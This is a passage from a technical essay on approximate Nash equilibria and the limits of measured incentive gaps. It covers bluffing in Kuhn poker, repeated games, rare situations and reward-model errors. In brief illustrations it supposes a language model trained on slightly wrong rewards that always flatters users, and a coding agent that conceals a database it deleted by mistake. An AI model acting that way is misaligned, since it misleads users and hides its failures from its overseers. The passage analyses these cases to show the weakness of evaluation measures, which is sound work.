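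An ε of 4 cents is consistent with what the participants did in the low-penalty game, but does not predict it. All 121 outcomes in which both travellers make the same claim, from 180 to 300 cents, are 4-cent equilibria. Someone who knew only that the incentive gap was at most 4 cents could not tell whether the airline would pay each traveller $1.80 or $3.00.

Practice doesn't necessarily bring people closer to the equilibrium. In another experiment, students played ten rounds with randomly matched partners in a version of the game where the equilibrium claim was 80. When R was 50, the average claim in the last five rounds was quite close to 80. When R was 10, the average started at about 180 and drifted up to 186. These players were people, not learning algorithms, but an algorithm that stopped training once the available gains fell below some threshold could stop at any common claim for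 which R − 1 was below that threshold.

### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

In both of these games, the players' payoffs are much higher or lower in the approximate equilibrium than in the exact one, so comparing payoffs would reveal the difference. That comparison fails in Kuhn poker, because agents with different strategies can all have an exploitability of exactly zero.

The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card. The first player can check or bet one more chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and loses his first chip. After a check, the second player can also check, or he can bet, and the first player then calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The value of the game to the first player is −1/18 of a chip.

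Her equilibrium strategies depend on a single number c, between 0 and 1/3, which is the probability that she bluffs by betting with a jack. With a king, she bets with probability 3c. With a queen, she never opens with a bet, but she calls a later bet with probability c + 1/3. When c = 0, she never opens with a bet at all, whereas when c = 1/3, she bets with every king and a third of her jacks, or 4/9 of all hands. An opponent who plays as well as possible does equally well on average against both strategies.

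When the first player holds a jack, checking and bluffing have the same average payoff in equilibrium. If she checks, she loses one chip, because the jack never wins at a showdown and she folds if he bets. If she bets and he has the king, he calls and she loses two. If he has the queen, he calls a third of the time, so she wins one chip with probability 2/3 and loses two with probability 1/3, which averages zero. Kings and queens are equally likely, so betting also loses one chip on average. She must still bluff one third as often as she bets with a king. If she bluffed more than that, he would always call with a queen, and if she bluffed less, he would never call with one. This fixes the ratio of bluffs to bets with a king, but not how often she bets.

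*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) examines whether a developer can deliberately choose a member of such a family. The experiments use regularised self-play, the approach behind DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego at master level. The agent improves its strategy step by step but is penalised for moving away from a reference strategy, which the algorithm resets from time to time to the agent's current strategy. When the reference initially chooses every action with equal probability, the agent in Kuhn poker ends up bluffing with about 18% of its jacks.

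Leal then started the reference at other members of the family, with bluffing rates across the whole range. The trained agents in Kuhn poker finished within 0.006 of the requested rate on average. Over five small games of this kind, the average error was 0.007 and the median exploitability, measured as the sum of both players' gaps, was below 0.0001. The final rate depended on the reference, not on the agent's own starting point. An agent that began with a bluffing rate of 0.05 and a reference of 0.30 finished at 0.30, and one that began at 0.30 with a reference of 0.05 finished at 0.05.

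Agents steered to nine different bluffing rates had expected payoffs that differed by less than 0.0002 of a chip against an opponent that responds optimally. But against a fixed opponent that folds too often, the payoff rose steadily with the bluffing rate. The choice among equilibria therefore affects the payoff when the opponent makes mistakes.

Some runs in which steering failed would still count as successes if judged by exploitability alone. In one of the five games, a request for a coordinate of 0.32 produced an agent at about 0.19, with an exploitability below 0.00000001. In another, where the coordinate can be anything from 0 to 1, agents trained with Leal's original settings had a median exploitability of 0.0007, but their coordinates varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10 between runs that differed only in their random seed.

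These games are very small, with 2 to 12 decision points, and the algorithm calculated payoffs exactly instead of estimating them from sample games. Larger systems may be harder to steer. But Kuhn poker has a family of equilibria regardless of how an agent is trained. A developer who objected to bluffing as a form of deception could not tell from an exploitability of zero whether their agent never bluffs or bluffs with a third of its jacks.

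### When lying is nearly optimal too

Economists faced a version of this problem in mechanism design, which studies how to choose the rules of an auction, vote or market so that self-interested participants produce a good result. Designers usually want participants to report their preferences truthfully. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar (2007) proposed encouraging this with differential privacy, a tool from data protection. A mechanism is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 1 + ε for small ε. If each participant's payoff lies between 0 and 1, nobody can gain more than about ε by lying to such a mechanism, whatever the others report.

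Suppose a software company asks 1,000 customers how much they would pay for a program, then draws a price at random, favouring prices with high expected revenue. Anyone may buy at the announced price. If ε is 0.01 and no customer's benefit can exceed 10 dollars, a customer gains at most about 10 cents on average by misstating what she would pay, so telling the truth is nearly optimal for her.

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2012), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, replied that the same calculation applies to every lie. Because no report has much effect on the outcome, a customer who lies can gain at most about 10 cents by switching to the truth. If all 1,000 customers falsely claimed that they would pay at most one dollar, each would be playing a nearly optimal strategy, and the company would set its price using 1,000 false answers. The guarantee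 of high revenue assumes that customers report truthfully, but a limit on how much they can gain by lying is no reason to expect that they will.

This is an unusually strong kind of approximate equilibrium, since truth-telling is within ε of the best strategy whatever the others do. But it doesn't single out the behaviour the designer wants, because every other strategy is also within ε of the best. Nissim and colleagues fix this by sometimes running a different mechanism, in which a false report lowers the participant's payoff by a definite amount. If the expected loss from a lie is larger than the most it could gain in the private mechanism, truth-telling is strictly best. Inspecting 5% of jobs served the same purpose in the inspection game.

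### What happens as ε goes to zero

In any one finite game, every ε-equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium if ε is small enough. For every distance r > 0, there is an ε > 0 such that every ε-equilibrium of that game lies within r of a Nash equilibrium.

1. Suppose the claim is false for some r. Then there is a sequence of profiles whose incentive gaps shrink to zero, although each profile is at least r away from every Nash equilibrium.
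2. A profile is a finite list of probabilities, each between 0 and 1. By a standard theorem, any infinite sequence of such lists has a subsequence that closes in on some limiting profile σ*.
3. Small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in expected payoffs, so the incentive gaps at σ* are the limit of the gaps along the subsequence, which is zero. Therefore σ* is a Nash equilibrium.
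4. The profiles in the subsequence come arbitrarily close to σ*, which contradicts the assumption that they all stay at least r away from every equilibrium.

The argument depends on the game being finite. Everett's penny game, which can go on forever, has no exact equilibrium for its ε-equilibria to approach.

More importantly, the proof doesn't establish how small ε has to be. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's game, halving ε can rule out (U, L) and force the players very close to the equilibrium at (D, R). If we fix player 1's payoff in the bottom-left cell at 1.01, D pays player 1 at least 0.01 more than U whatever player 2 does. With ε = 0.01, the players can still be at (U, L). With ε = 0.005, the bound on lower-paying actions limits U to a probability of 1/2. Player 2 then expects at least 250 from R and only 1 from L, so L can have a probability of at most 0.005/249, or about 0.00002. Because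 player 2 is almost certain to choose R, D is worth nearly 500 more than U to player 1, which limits U to a probability of about 0.00001.

But if the payoff in that cell were 1.000001, the same thing would happen only when ε fell below about 0.000001. So no single ε works for all games, even those with just two players and two actions each.

For games with three or more players, the ε needed to guarantee play close to an exact equilibrium can be too small for any practical purpose. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) shows that some of these games have only one equilibrium and yet have ε-equilibria at a distance of almost 1 from it, for an ε that is doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. At that distance, a player takes some action almost always in one profile and almost never in the other. A doubly exponentially small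 ε has the form 1/2^(2^k), where k grows with the size of the game. When k is 10, ε is already 1 divided by a 309-digit number.

Such numbers can arise because payoffs in a three-player game depend on products of the other players' probabilities. This makes it possible to construct a game in which each of a series of equilibrium probabilities is the square of the one before. Squaring 1/2 ten times gives 1/2^1024. Etessami and Yannakakis reduce problems about long arithmetic calculations to games in which one action has a probability of either 0 or nearly 1, depending on the result of the calculation. If the result is positive but extremely small, players who ignore gains of that size can behave as though it were zero. They compare this to a physical system whose forces nearly cancel even though it is far from its point of balance.

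In two-player games, ε does not have to be as small. For any desired distance, there is an ε that guarantees every ε-equilibrium lies within that distance of an exact equilibrium, and the number of digits needed to write this ε grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision required. It can still be very small, as the 1.000001 example suggests, but a computer can write it down. For some special classes of game, a much larger ε is known to be enough.

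In games with three or more players, it is also hard to avoid the problem by calculating an actual equilibrium to a few decimal places and comparing the agents with it. Etessami and Yannakakis show that estimating one probability in an equilibrium to within any constant error below 1/2 is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether the square roots of some given whole numbers add up to at most another given whole number. Researchers have been trying since the 1970s to find out whether even a proposed answer to that problem can be verified efficiently. The result holds even for games with only one equilibrium, so the difficulty doesn't come from choosing among several.

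Conversely, strategies close to an equilibrium can have a large incentive gap. Arieli and Babichenko (2018), in *Simple approximate equilibria in games with many players*, construct a game in which pairs of players each choose 0 or 1, and one member of each pair wants to match while the other wants to differ. Many more observers each watch a different group containing half of these players, and bet on whether about half of that group will choose 1. In equilibrium, the paired players all choose 1 with probability 1/2, and every observer bets that about half of their group will choose 1.

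If each of the paired players has to round the probability of 1/2 slightly up or down, at least half of them must round in the same direction, and some observer is watching a group made up entirely of players who did. The small errors in that group add up, so the observer's bet usually loses, and the observer could gain more than 0.1 by changing it. Rounding the equilibrium to nearby values therefore never gives even a 0.1-equilibrium. The theorem has little bearing on games of ordinary size, however. In Arieli and Babichenko's statement of it, ruling out rounding to the nearest thirds takes more than 2^576 players. With a small, fixed number of players and payoffs between 0 and 1, small changes in strategy have only small effects on incentives.

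A developer might still want to know whether all ε-equilibria of their game are alike, but there is probably no quick general test. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) shows that, for any ε below 1/8 on normalised payoffs, deciding whether a two-player game has two ε-equilibria at least a given distance apart takes at least quasi-polynomial time in the worst case. This result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the difficulty of a standard problem in logic. The same lower bound applies to deciding whether some ε-equilibrium gives a particular player less than a stated payoff. Brute-force search solves such problems in quasi-polynomial time, so there is little room for a better general method.

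## Long games and rare situations

In a game with many moves, a strategy specifies an action for every possible situation. The incentive gap is an average of the losses from all these actions, so a loss in one round out of a thousand, or in a situation that almost never arises, has little effect on it. An agent can have a tiny gap and still take an action with a very large loss at a particular moment.

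### A thousand rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

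Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, see each other's choice after each round, and care about their average payoff per round. In every Nash equilibrium of this longer game, both players defect in every round. If a player sometimes cooperated, there would be a last round in which this happened. That player could gain at least 1 point by defecting in that round and then continuing to defect. The other player could not punish this, because both would have defected in the remaining rounds anyway.

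Suppose each player cooperates until someone defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. A player who defects in round 1 earns 5 points once and 1 point in each of the other 999 rounds, a total of 1,004 instead of 3,000. A player who defects in round 999 gains 2 points and loses them in round 1,000. The best deviation is to defect only in the last round, for a gain of 5 − 3 = 2 points. Averaged over 1,000 rounds, the gain is 0.002, so conditional cooperation is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.002. Each player earns three times as many points as in the exact equilibrium.

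If ε were below 0.001, the players could not cooperate at all in pure strategies, because whoever cooperated last could gain at least 1 point by defecting. But in a game of a million rounds, ε would have to be below 0.000001 to have the same effect.

In this case, the approximate equilibrium is better for both players than the exact one, but a very unequal arrangement can also be an equilibrium with the same ε. Suppose that in the first six of every ten rounds, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, and in the other four both cooperate. If either player departs from this pattern, both defect from then on. Player 1 averages 4.2 points a round and player 2 only 1.2, but player 2 would get only 1 point a round if the arrangement broke down. The most either player can gain is again 2 points, by defecting in the last round, so this is also a 0.002-equilibrium.

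Benoît and Krishna (1996) prove in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that if a game lasts long enough and the players are patient enough, then for any positive ε, approximate equilibria can come as close as one likes to almost any division of payoffs the game allows. The main restriction is that each player must receive at least as much as they could secure against opponents trying to minimize their payoff, which is 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma.

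Economists first studied this effect in markets. In Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), a fixed number of firms repeatedly choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. Each firm settles for a response close to its best one. When the industry's lifetime is long compared with the number of firms, there are approximate equilibria in which a cartel lasts for any given length of time. When the number of firms is large compared with the industry's lifetime, every approximate equilibrium is close to ordinary competition. A cartel is good for the firms but bad for their customers, who aren't players in the game. We therefore can't tell from the size of ε whether a departure from the exact equilibrium is good for outsiders.

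### The link to games without end

Conditional cooperation is an exact equilibrium if the game never ends and the players are patient enough. Suppose a point in the next round is worth δ points now. A player who defects gains 2 points at once and loses 2 in every later round, so defecting has no net benefit if δ is at least 1/2. If the game instead ends after 1,000 rounds, a player gains by defecting in the last round, but that round is only a small part of the game.

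*Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1983) proves a general version of this link for subgame-perfect equilibria. In these, the strategies form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players would never reach. Provided that payoffs in the distant future have little weight, the subgame-perfect equilibria of an endless game are the limits of approximate ones in shortened versions, as the shortened game grows longer and ε shrinks to zero. *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1986) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the equilibria of a game to arise as limits of ε-equilibria of games with fewer strategies. One application is replacing a continuous choice, such as a price, with a fine grid of values.

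An ε-equilibrium of a long game may be a good description of players who behave as if the game had no end. Benoît and Krishna doubt that rational players would treat a known, finite number of rounds as endless. They also note that modelling the game as endless gives little reason to expect the behaviour that experimenters typically see near the end of repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

### Judging a deviation where it happens

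The gain of 2 points in round 1,000 looks small from the start of the game, but players who reach that last round are choosing between 3 points and 5. The definition of an ε-equilibrium uses the ex ante gap, which averages the gain from deviating over the whole game, whereas the conditional gap measures the gain in the situation where the deviation happens.

Discounting future payoffs has the same effect as averaging. If a point in each round is worth 99% of a point in the round before, a gain of 2 points in round 1,000 is worth less than 0.0001 points in round 1.

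Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, give an example with only one player. In each period, the player can continue, which leaves the payoff unchanged, or stop, which ends the game and loses 1 point. The best plan is never to stop. But if the player discounts by 10% a period, a plan to continue for 44 periods and then stop has an ex ante gap of less than 0.01 and a conditional gap of 1 point when the time comes to stop.

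To exclude such plans, Mailath and colleagues require that, at every point in the game, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy from then on, with the gain valued at that point. They call this a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this requirement rules out all cooperation in pure strategies whenever ε is less than 1 point.

1. In the last round, defecting gains at least 1 point whatever the other player does, so both players must defect regardless of what happened earlier.
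2. What they do in round 999 can therefore no longer affect round 1,000. Defecting in round 999 also gains at least 1 point, so both players must defect there too.
3. The same reasoning applies to round 998 and every earlier round.

The result depends on measuring each gain in the points of the round where it occurs. If we divide every payoff by 1,000 before applying the new definition, the gain in the last round is still 0.002, so the new definition makes no difference.

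Radner also considered a compromise, which averages the gain over the rounds that remain instead of the whole game. Mailath and colleagues point out that this still allows long periods of cooperation. With ε = 0.01, for example, the players could cooperate for the first 801 rounds and then defect. A player who defected early, in round 801, could gain 2 points, which averages to 0.01 over the 200 rounds that remain.

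Benoît and Krishna discuss another alternative, which limits the total gain from deviating instead of the average. They note that a total gain may be small compared with the payoff of the whole game but large compared with what is left near the end. In the prisoner's dilemma, limiting the total to less than 1 point from every stage onwards would again exclude cooperation in pure strategies, but only because the smallest gain from defecting is a whole point.

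If players can vary their actions continuously, the gain from deviating may be arbitrarily small. Suppose some firms each produce slightly less than they would in equilibrium. They all earn a little more, and any one of them could gain only a minute amount by returning to its equilibrium output. If they do this in each of the last several thousand rounds, the extra profits add up, and the threat of losing them is enough to sustain a full cartel in the earlier rounds. Benoît and Krishna prove that in games of this kind with an inefficient equilibrium, any positive limit on the total gain from deviating permits almost the full range of outcomes once the game is long enough. They credit the theorem to Chou and Geanakoplos.

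Measuring the gain from a deviation at the point where it happens also rules out desirable behaviour. Conditional cooperation can be an exact equilibrium in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Mailath and colleagues note that no finitely repeated version has a similar equilibrium under their definition if ε is small. A developer who wanted two agents to cooperate for 1,000 rounds would have to accept a conditional gap of 2 points in the last round.

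### Situations that rarely arise

A large loss can add little to an agent's ex ante gap if it occurs only in a rare situation, just as it can in a long game. If a situation arises with probability 1 in 10,000 and the agent forgoes 10 units of payoff in it, this adds 10/10,000 = 0.001 to the gap. More generally, if a situation has probability π and the agent could gain g by acting differently in it, then π × g can't exceed ε. The table shows how much an agent with ε = 0.001 could give up each time the situation arises.

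| Probability of the situation | Largest possible loss in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 0 | no limit |

The arithmetic is the same as for the bound ε/d on how often a player takes an action that lowers its payoff by d, except that the agent can now take that action every time the situation arises.

Suppose a developer scores a language model's answers from 0 to 1, and one conversation in 10,000 comes from someone having a medical emergency. Giving the worst possible answer in all of those conversations would add at most 0.0001 to the model's gap. If the model had a million conversations a day, about 100 people would get that answer daily. A developer who measured the conditional gap by sampling conversations at random would need about 100,000 of them to find ten emergencies.

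*Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games* (Myerson and Reny, 2020) defines a stricter notion, the conditional ε-equilibrium. A player who observes any event with positive probability, however unlikely, must then be within ε of the best available payoff. Every conditional ε-equilibrium is also an ordinary ε-equilibrium. The agent that forgoes 10 units in a rare situation would fail this test unless ε was at least 10.

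An earlier draft by Myerson and Reny (2017) exempted a set of observations with a total probability of at most ε². For ε = 0.01 this is 1 in 10,000, so the agent could still have forgone its 10 units. But the exemption applied only if the observations were this unlikely whatever strategies the players used, so no player could exploit it by bringing them about. The draft included the exemption because, in some games with infinitely many possible observations, no strategies satisfy the requirement everywhere. The published definition exempts only events with a probability of zero.

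### How the players get there

The probability of a situation often depends on what the players do, so a situation that never arises in training may arise every time against a different opponent. Whether a small gap limits the agent's losses there depends on whether an opponent can cause the situation and would gain by doing so.

Suppose the opponent in a zero-sum game with a value of 0 can open with a normal move or a strange one. After the normal move, both sides play well and the agent averages 0. The strange move is a mistake, and the best reply to it would win the agent 3 points. If the opponent always plays the normal move, the agent's reply to the strange one doesn't affect the agent's own incentive gap, which is zero in every row of this table.

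| Agent's reply to the strange move | Agent's payoff after it | Agent's conditional gap | Opponent's incentive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Losing | −1 | 4 | 1 |

An opponent that truly best-responds would play the strange move only if the agent gave the losing reply, and would then win 1 point. A small gap for the opponent therefore rules out large losses of this kind. It doesn't rule out the weak reply, which wastes 2 points but still leaves the opponent worse off than after the normal move. If the strange move were a 100-point mistake, the agent could waste all 100 points without giving the opponent a reason to play it.

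This protection also requires the opponent to find the profitable route. An attacker produced by search or training may miss it. A small measured gap is then weak evidence about positions that a different attacker could reach, such as the unfamiliar ones that attackers have led strong Go programs into. Outside zero-sum games, an opponent may be able to cause a situation but have no reason to. For example, an automated attacker that earns points only for making a language model produce insults gains nothing by leading the model into a conversation where the model would give dangerous medical advice.

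An opponent often controls only some of the events that lead to a rare situation. A poker player, for example, can choose an unusual bet but not the cards. If the agent responds badly to that bet only when it holds a hand it receives once in 10,000 deals, an opponent who always makes the bet will still encounter the mistake only once in 10,000 deals. If the agent loses 10 extra chips each time, the opponent gains an average of at most 0.001 chips per deal.

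Some situations arise only if the agent makes a mistake. Suppose a coding agent's strategy never deletes a customer's database, but a malfunction causes the agent to delete one anyway. The agent could then report the loss or conceal it. Two strategies that differ only in this choice have the same incentive gap, because the situation never arises while the agent follows either one, whatever the opponent does.

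### Subgame perfection

A situation that never arises can still matter, because the players' plans for it may be what prevents it. Suppose a new firm is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the established firm gets 10. If it enters, the established firm can share the market, which gives each firm 4, or start a price war, which leaves each with -2. If the established firm plans a price war and the new firm stays out, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so both incentive gaps are zero. But if the new firm enters by mistake, the established firm gets 6 less by carrying out its plan than by sharing the market.

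Myerson and Reny make the same point about equilibrium in general. The payoff a player expects from a deviation depends on how the others would respond, so an irrational planned response can make a good deviation look bad.

Subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, excludes the price war. It requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning any part of the game that starts when the players know everything that has happened so far. Once the new firm has entered, the only equilibrium is to share the market. Subgame perfection also requires the best reply in the strange-move example, if the agent can see the move. It applies even at points that players can reach only through their own mistakes.

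Requiring subgame perfection can fail to rule out any equilibria when players have hidden information. In Kuhn poker, for example, neither player knows the other's card, so no subgame begins after the deal, and every equilibrium of the whole game is subgame perfect.

If players take turns and can see every earlier move, a program can find a subgame-perfect equilibrium by working backwards from the end and visiting each position once. The time needed is proportional to the size of the game, but Go has about 10^170 legal positions, which is far too many to visit. If players move simultaneously or have hidden information, the program must instead find an equilibrium of each subgame. Outside two-player zero-sum games, that problem is PPAD-hard in general.

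### Trembling hands

Trembling-hand perfection, which Selten proposed in 1975, also covers games with hidden information. At every decision, players have a small probability of choosing each available action by mistake, so every situation in a finite game has a positive probability. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of games with these mistakes, or trembles, as their probabilities shrink to zero.

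In the market example, even a very small chance that the new firm enters by mistake makes planning a price war worse than planning to share the market, so an exact equilibrium rules out the threat. An approximate equilibrium can still allow it. If the new firm enters by mistake 1% of the time, planning a price war lowers the established firm's expected payoff by only 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, which an ε of 0.06 permits. Ruling out the threat therefore requires combining the trembles with a conditional test. Myerson and Reny show that, in finite games, this combination gives exactly the strategies of sequential equilibria, a standard refinement closely related to trembling-hand perfection. A strategy profile belongs to a sequential equilibrium if and only if, for every positive ε, there is a conditional ε-equilibrium arbitrarily close to it in which players use every action with positive probability.

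Allowing for trembles still leaves open how an agent should interpret an unexpected move. If an opponent makes a bet that they should never make, the agent has to estimate which cards they hold, and that depends on which cards make the mistake more likely. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium only has to be the limit of equilibria under some pattern of trembles, which needn't resemble the mistakes of real opponents.

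The method also fails if players have a continuous range of actions, because no strategy can give every action a positive probability. In one of Myerson and Reny's examples, chance draws a number between 0 and 1. Player 1 sees it and names a number, and player 2 sees both and names another. Each player gets 1 point if all three numbers match and nothing otherwise. Suppose both players ignore what they see and name numbers at random. Player 1 can't gain by naming the right number, because player 2 would still answer at random. Player 2 could gain by naming the same number after a match, but player 1's random number has zero probability of matching. The strategies therefore pass the conditional test even though both players could easily get a full point.

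To exclude such cases, Myerson and Reny apply the test to a family of slightly altered games, so that each possible action has a positive probability in some of them. They also alter the probabilities of chance events. Otherwise, a player who saw an event with probability zero would attribute it to another player's deviation whenever possible, even when chance was the more sensible explanation. They prove that equilibria of this kind exist in a large class of games. The developer of a language model faces a similar problem, because the number of possible prompts, though finite, is far too large for training to give each one a noticeable probability.

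For two-player games, finding a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is in the same complexity class as finding an ordinary equilibrium. It takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree if the game is zero-sum, and in general it is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. With three or more players, even checking whether a given equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect is NP-hard. In practice, the trembles may also have to be so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to zero.

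An option that takes less computation is to keep the trembles at a fixed size and make the players sometimes choose random actions during training. If each player slips with probability 1% at each decision, and ε in the resulting game is 0.001, then an agent can lose at most 0.1 on average in a situation that arises whenever one particular slip occurs. The protection weakens quickly as more slips are required. A situation that requires three such slips has a probability of one in a million, and the agent could lose up to 1,000 there.

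## Small changes in payoffs

The payoffs in a training game are often estimates. For example, a developer who wants a language model to give good answers may train it on scores from a reward model, a second model fitted to human judgements. If those scores are slightly wrong, an exact equilibrium of the training game is only an approximate equilibrium of the game the developer intended. The error may be harmless, but some equilibria disappear after an arbitrarily small change in payoffs.

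### Perfect training on slightly wrong payoffs

Suppose two games have the same players and actions, and each player's payoffs in the two games differ by at most h at every outcome. Then every Nash equilibrium of one game is a 2h-equilibrium of the other. Let uᵢ be player i's expected payoff in the training game and wᵢ the same player's expected payoff in the intended game. Expected payoffs are averages over outcomes, so uᵢ and wᵢ also differ by at most h, whatever strategies the players use. If σ is an equilibrium of the training game, and player i considers switching to some other strategy τ, then:

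1. wᵢ(τ, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(τ, σ₋ᵢ) + h, because the payoffs from switching differ by at most h.
2. uᵢ(τ, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σ), because switching gains nothing in the training game.
3. uᵢ(σ) ≤ wᵢ(σ) + h, because the payoffs from not switching also differ by at most h.

Together, these steps give wᵢ(τ, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ wᵢ(σ) + 2h. If training reaches only an ε-equilibrium, the second step must allow a gain of up to ε from switching, so the bound on the total gain rises from 2h to ε + 2h.

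So if a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 with errors of up to 0.05, perfect training guarantees only that the incentive gap in the intended game is at most 0.1, and further training on the same scores can't improve that guarantee. Suppose again that a candid answer should score 0.90 and a flattering, misleading one 0.89. If the reward model gives them 0.89 and 0.90 instead, a perfectly trained model flatters the user every time. Its incentive gap in the intended game is 0.01, the same as if it had been trained imperfectly on the correct scores and always flattered.

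The agent still rarely takes actions that are much worse than the best one. If an action is worse than the best one by d > 2h in the intended game, it is worse by at least d − 2h in the training game. An agent with a training gap of ε therefore takes it with probability at most ε/(d − 2h). With h = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the agent gives an answer that deserves 0.5 less than the best with probability at most 2.5%, compared with at most 2% if the scores were exact.

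These bounds require h to cover the largest error, not the average one. A reward model could be accurate to within 0.01 on nearly all answers but overrate one rare kind of bad answer by 0.5, and training would then push the language model towards that kind. Errors can also add up over a long task, and Mailath and colleagues allow for this in their version of the theorem. If an agent takes 50 steps and the reward for each is wrong by up to 0.01, its total payoff may be wrong by as much as 0.5.

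Some large errors do no harm. If the reward model scored every answer 0.3 too high, no strategy would become more or less attractive. In *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) therefore compare two games by the largest difference in what a player gains from switching actions. This number can replace 2h in the bound above and is never larger than 2h.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the protection against every opponent also holds approximately. If the intended game has value v to player 1, the training game has value at least v − h. A strategy that guarantees player 1 at least v − h in the training game therefore guarantees at least v − 2h in the intended game.

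### From approximate to exact equilibrium

Conversely, any ε-equilibrium in which every player uses a pure strategy is an exact equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the original ones by at most ε/2. We can construct that game by raising each player's payoff at the ε-equilibrium by ε/2 and lowering by ε/2 whatever the player would get by switching alone. This reduces the gain from each switch by ε, which was the most any player could gain, so no player can now gain by switching alone.

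In the traveller's dilemma with a reward of 2 dollars, when two travellers both claim 100 dollars, either could get 101 by claiming 99 instead. If we change the payoffs of 100 and 101 to 100.50, the pair of claims becomes an exact equilibrium. We can't tell from the claims alone whether the travellers are ignoring a gain of one dollar or responding perfectly to slightly different payoffs, perhaps because they mildly dislike undercutting each other.

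An approximate equilibrium in mixed strategies is not always an exact equilibrium of a game with similar payoffs. In an example from Mailath and colleagues, one of player 1's two actions always gives a payoff 1 lower than the other. If player 1 takes the worse action 1% of the time, switching entirely to the better one would raise their expected payoff by only 0.01. But the worse action remains worse in every game whose payoffs each differ from the original by less than 0.5, so no exact equilibrium of such a game includes it.

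The stricter definition of a well-supported ε-equilibrium excludes this kind of mistake. A strategy profile meets it exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the original's by at most ε/2. One direction follows from applying the 2h proof to each action separately. For the other, suppose a player's best action yields M. Every action the player uses then yields between M − ε and M, so adding or subtracting at most ε/2 makes them all yield M − ε/2. Lowering the payoffs of unused actions by ε/2 ensures that none of them is better.

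A perfectly trained agent with reward errors of up to h therefore takes only actions with payoffs within 2h of the best available in the intended game, given the other players' strategies.

### Equilibria that disappear

A sufficiently small change in payoffs can't create an equilibrium far from all the existing ones. Suppose the payoffs of a series of games approach those of the intended game, and their equilibria approach some profile σ*. The incentive gaps of these equilibria in the intended game shrink to zero by the 2h bound, so the gap at σ* is zero and σ* is an equilibrium of the intended game.

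*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* (2017) quantifies this property for two-player games. It defines a game as (ε, Δ) perturbation stable if, after any change of up to ε in each payoff, every equilibrium of the changed game is within distance Δ of an original one. Every game satisfies this with Δ = 1, the largest possible distance, so the definition is informative only for Δ < 1.

But an equilibrium of the original game may have no equilibrium near it after the change. In the following game, each player gets 1 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise.

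| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(B, B) is a Nash equilibrium because a player who alone switches to A still gets 0. Suppose instead that choosing A while the other player chooses B gives a small positive payoff η. Then A is better than B whatever the other player does, and (A, A) is the only equilibrium, however small η is. If the payoff is −η, (B, B) is a strict equilibrium. Whether (B, B) is an equilibrium therefore depends on the sign of a payoff that may be too small to measure.

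Candogan and colleagues give an example in which a tiny payoff change also affects whether play settles down.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

If θ is 0.001, the only equilibrium is (B, B), and player 2 gets 2. If θ is −0.001, the only equilibrium is mixed. Player 1 chooses A with probability 2/3, player 2 chooses A with probability about 0.001, and player 2's average payoff is 2/3.

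Suppose the players start with pure strategies and take turns switching to any strategy that pays more. When θ is 0.001, they reach (B, B) and stop. When θ is −0.001, player 1 leaves (B, B) to gain 0.001, and the players then cycle through all four cells forever. At one point in each cycle, player 2 can gain 2 by switching.

Candogan and colleagues also identify games in which this kind of instability is limited. In a potential game, any player's gain from switching actions equals the change in a single function of all players' actions, so a series of profitable switches can't return to where it started. If every gain from switching in another game is within δ of the corresponding gain in a potential game, a series of profitable switches eventually stays within the set of Nδ-equilibria, where N is the number of pure strategy profiles. For two players with ten actions each, N is 100, so a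 δ of 0.001 gives an incentive gap of at most 0.1.

### Strict equilibria and the m/2 bound

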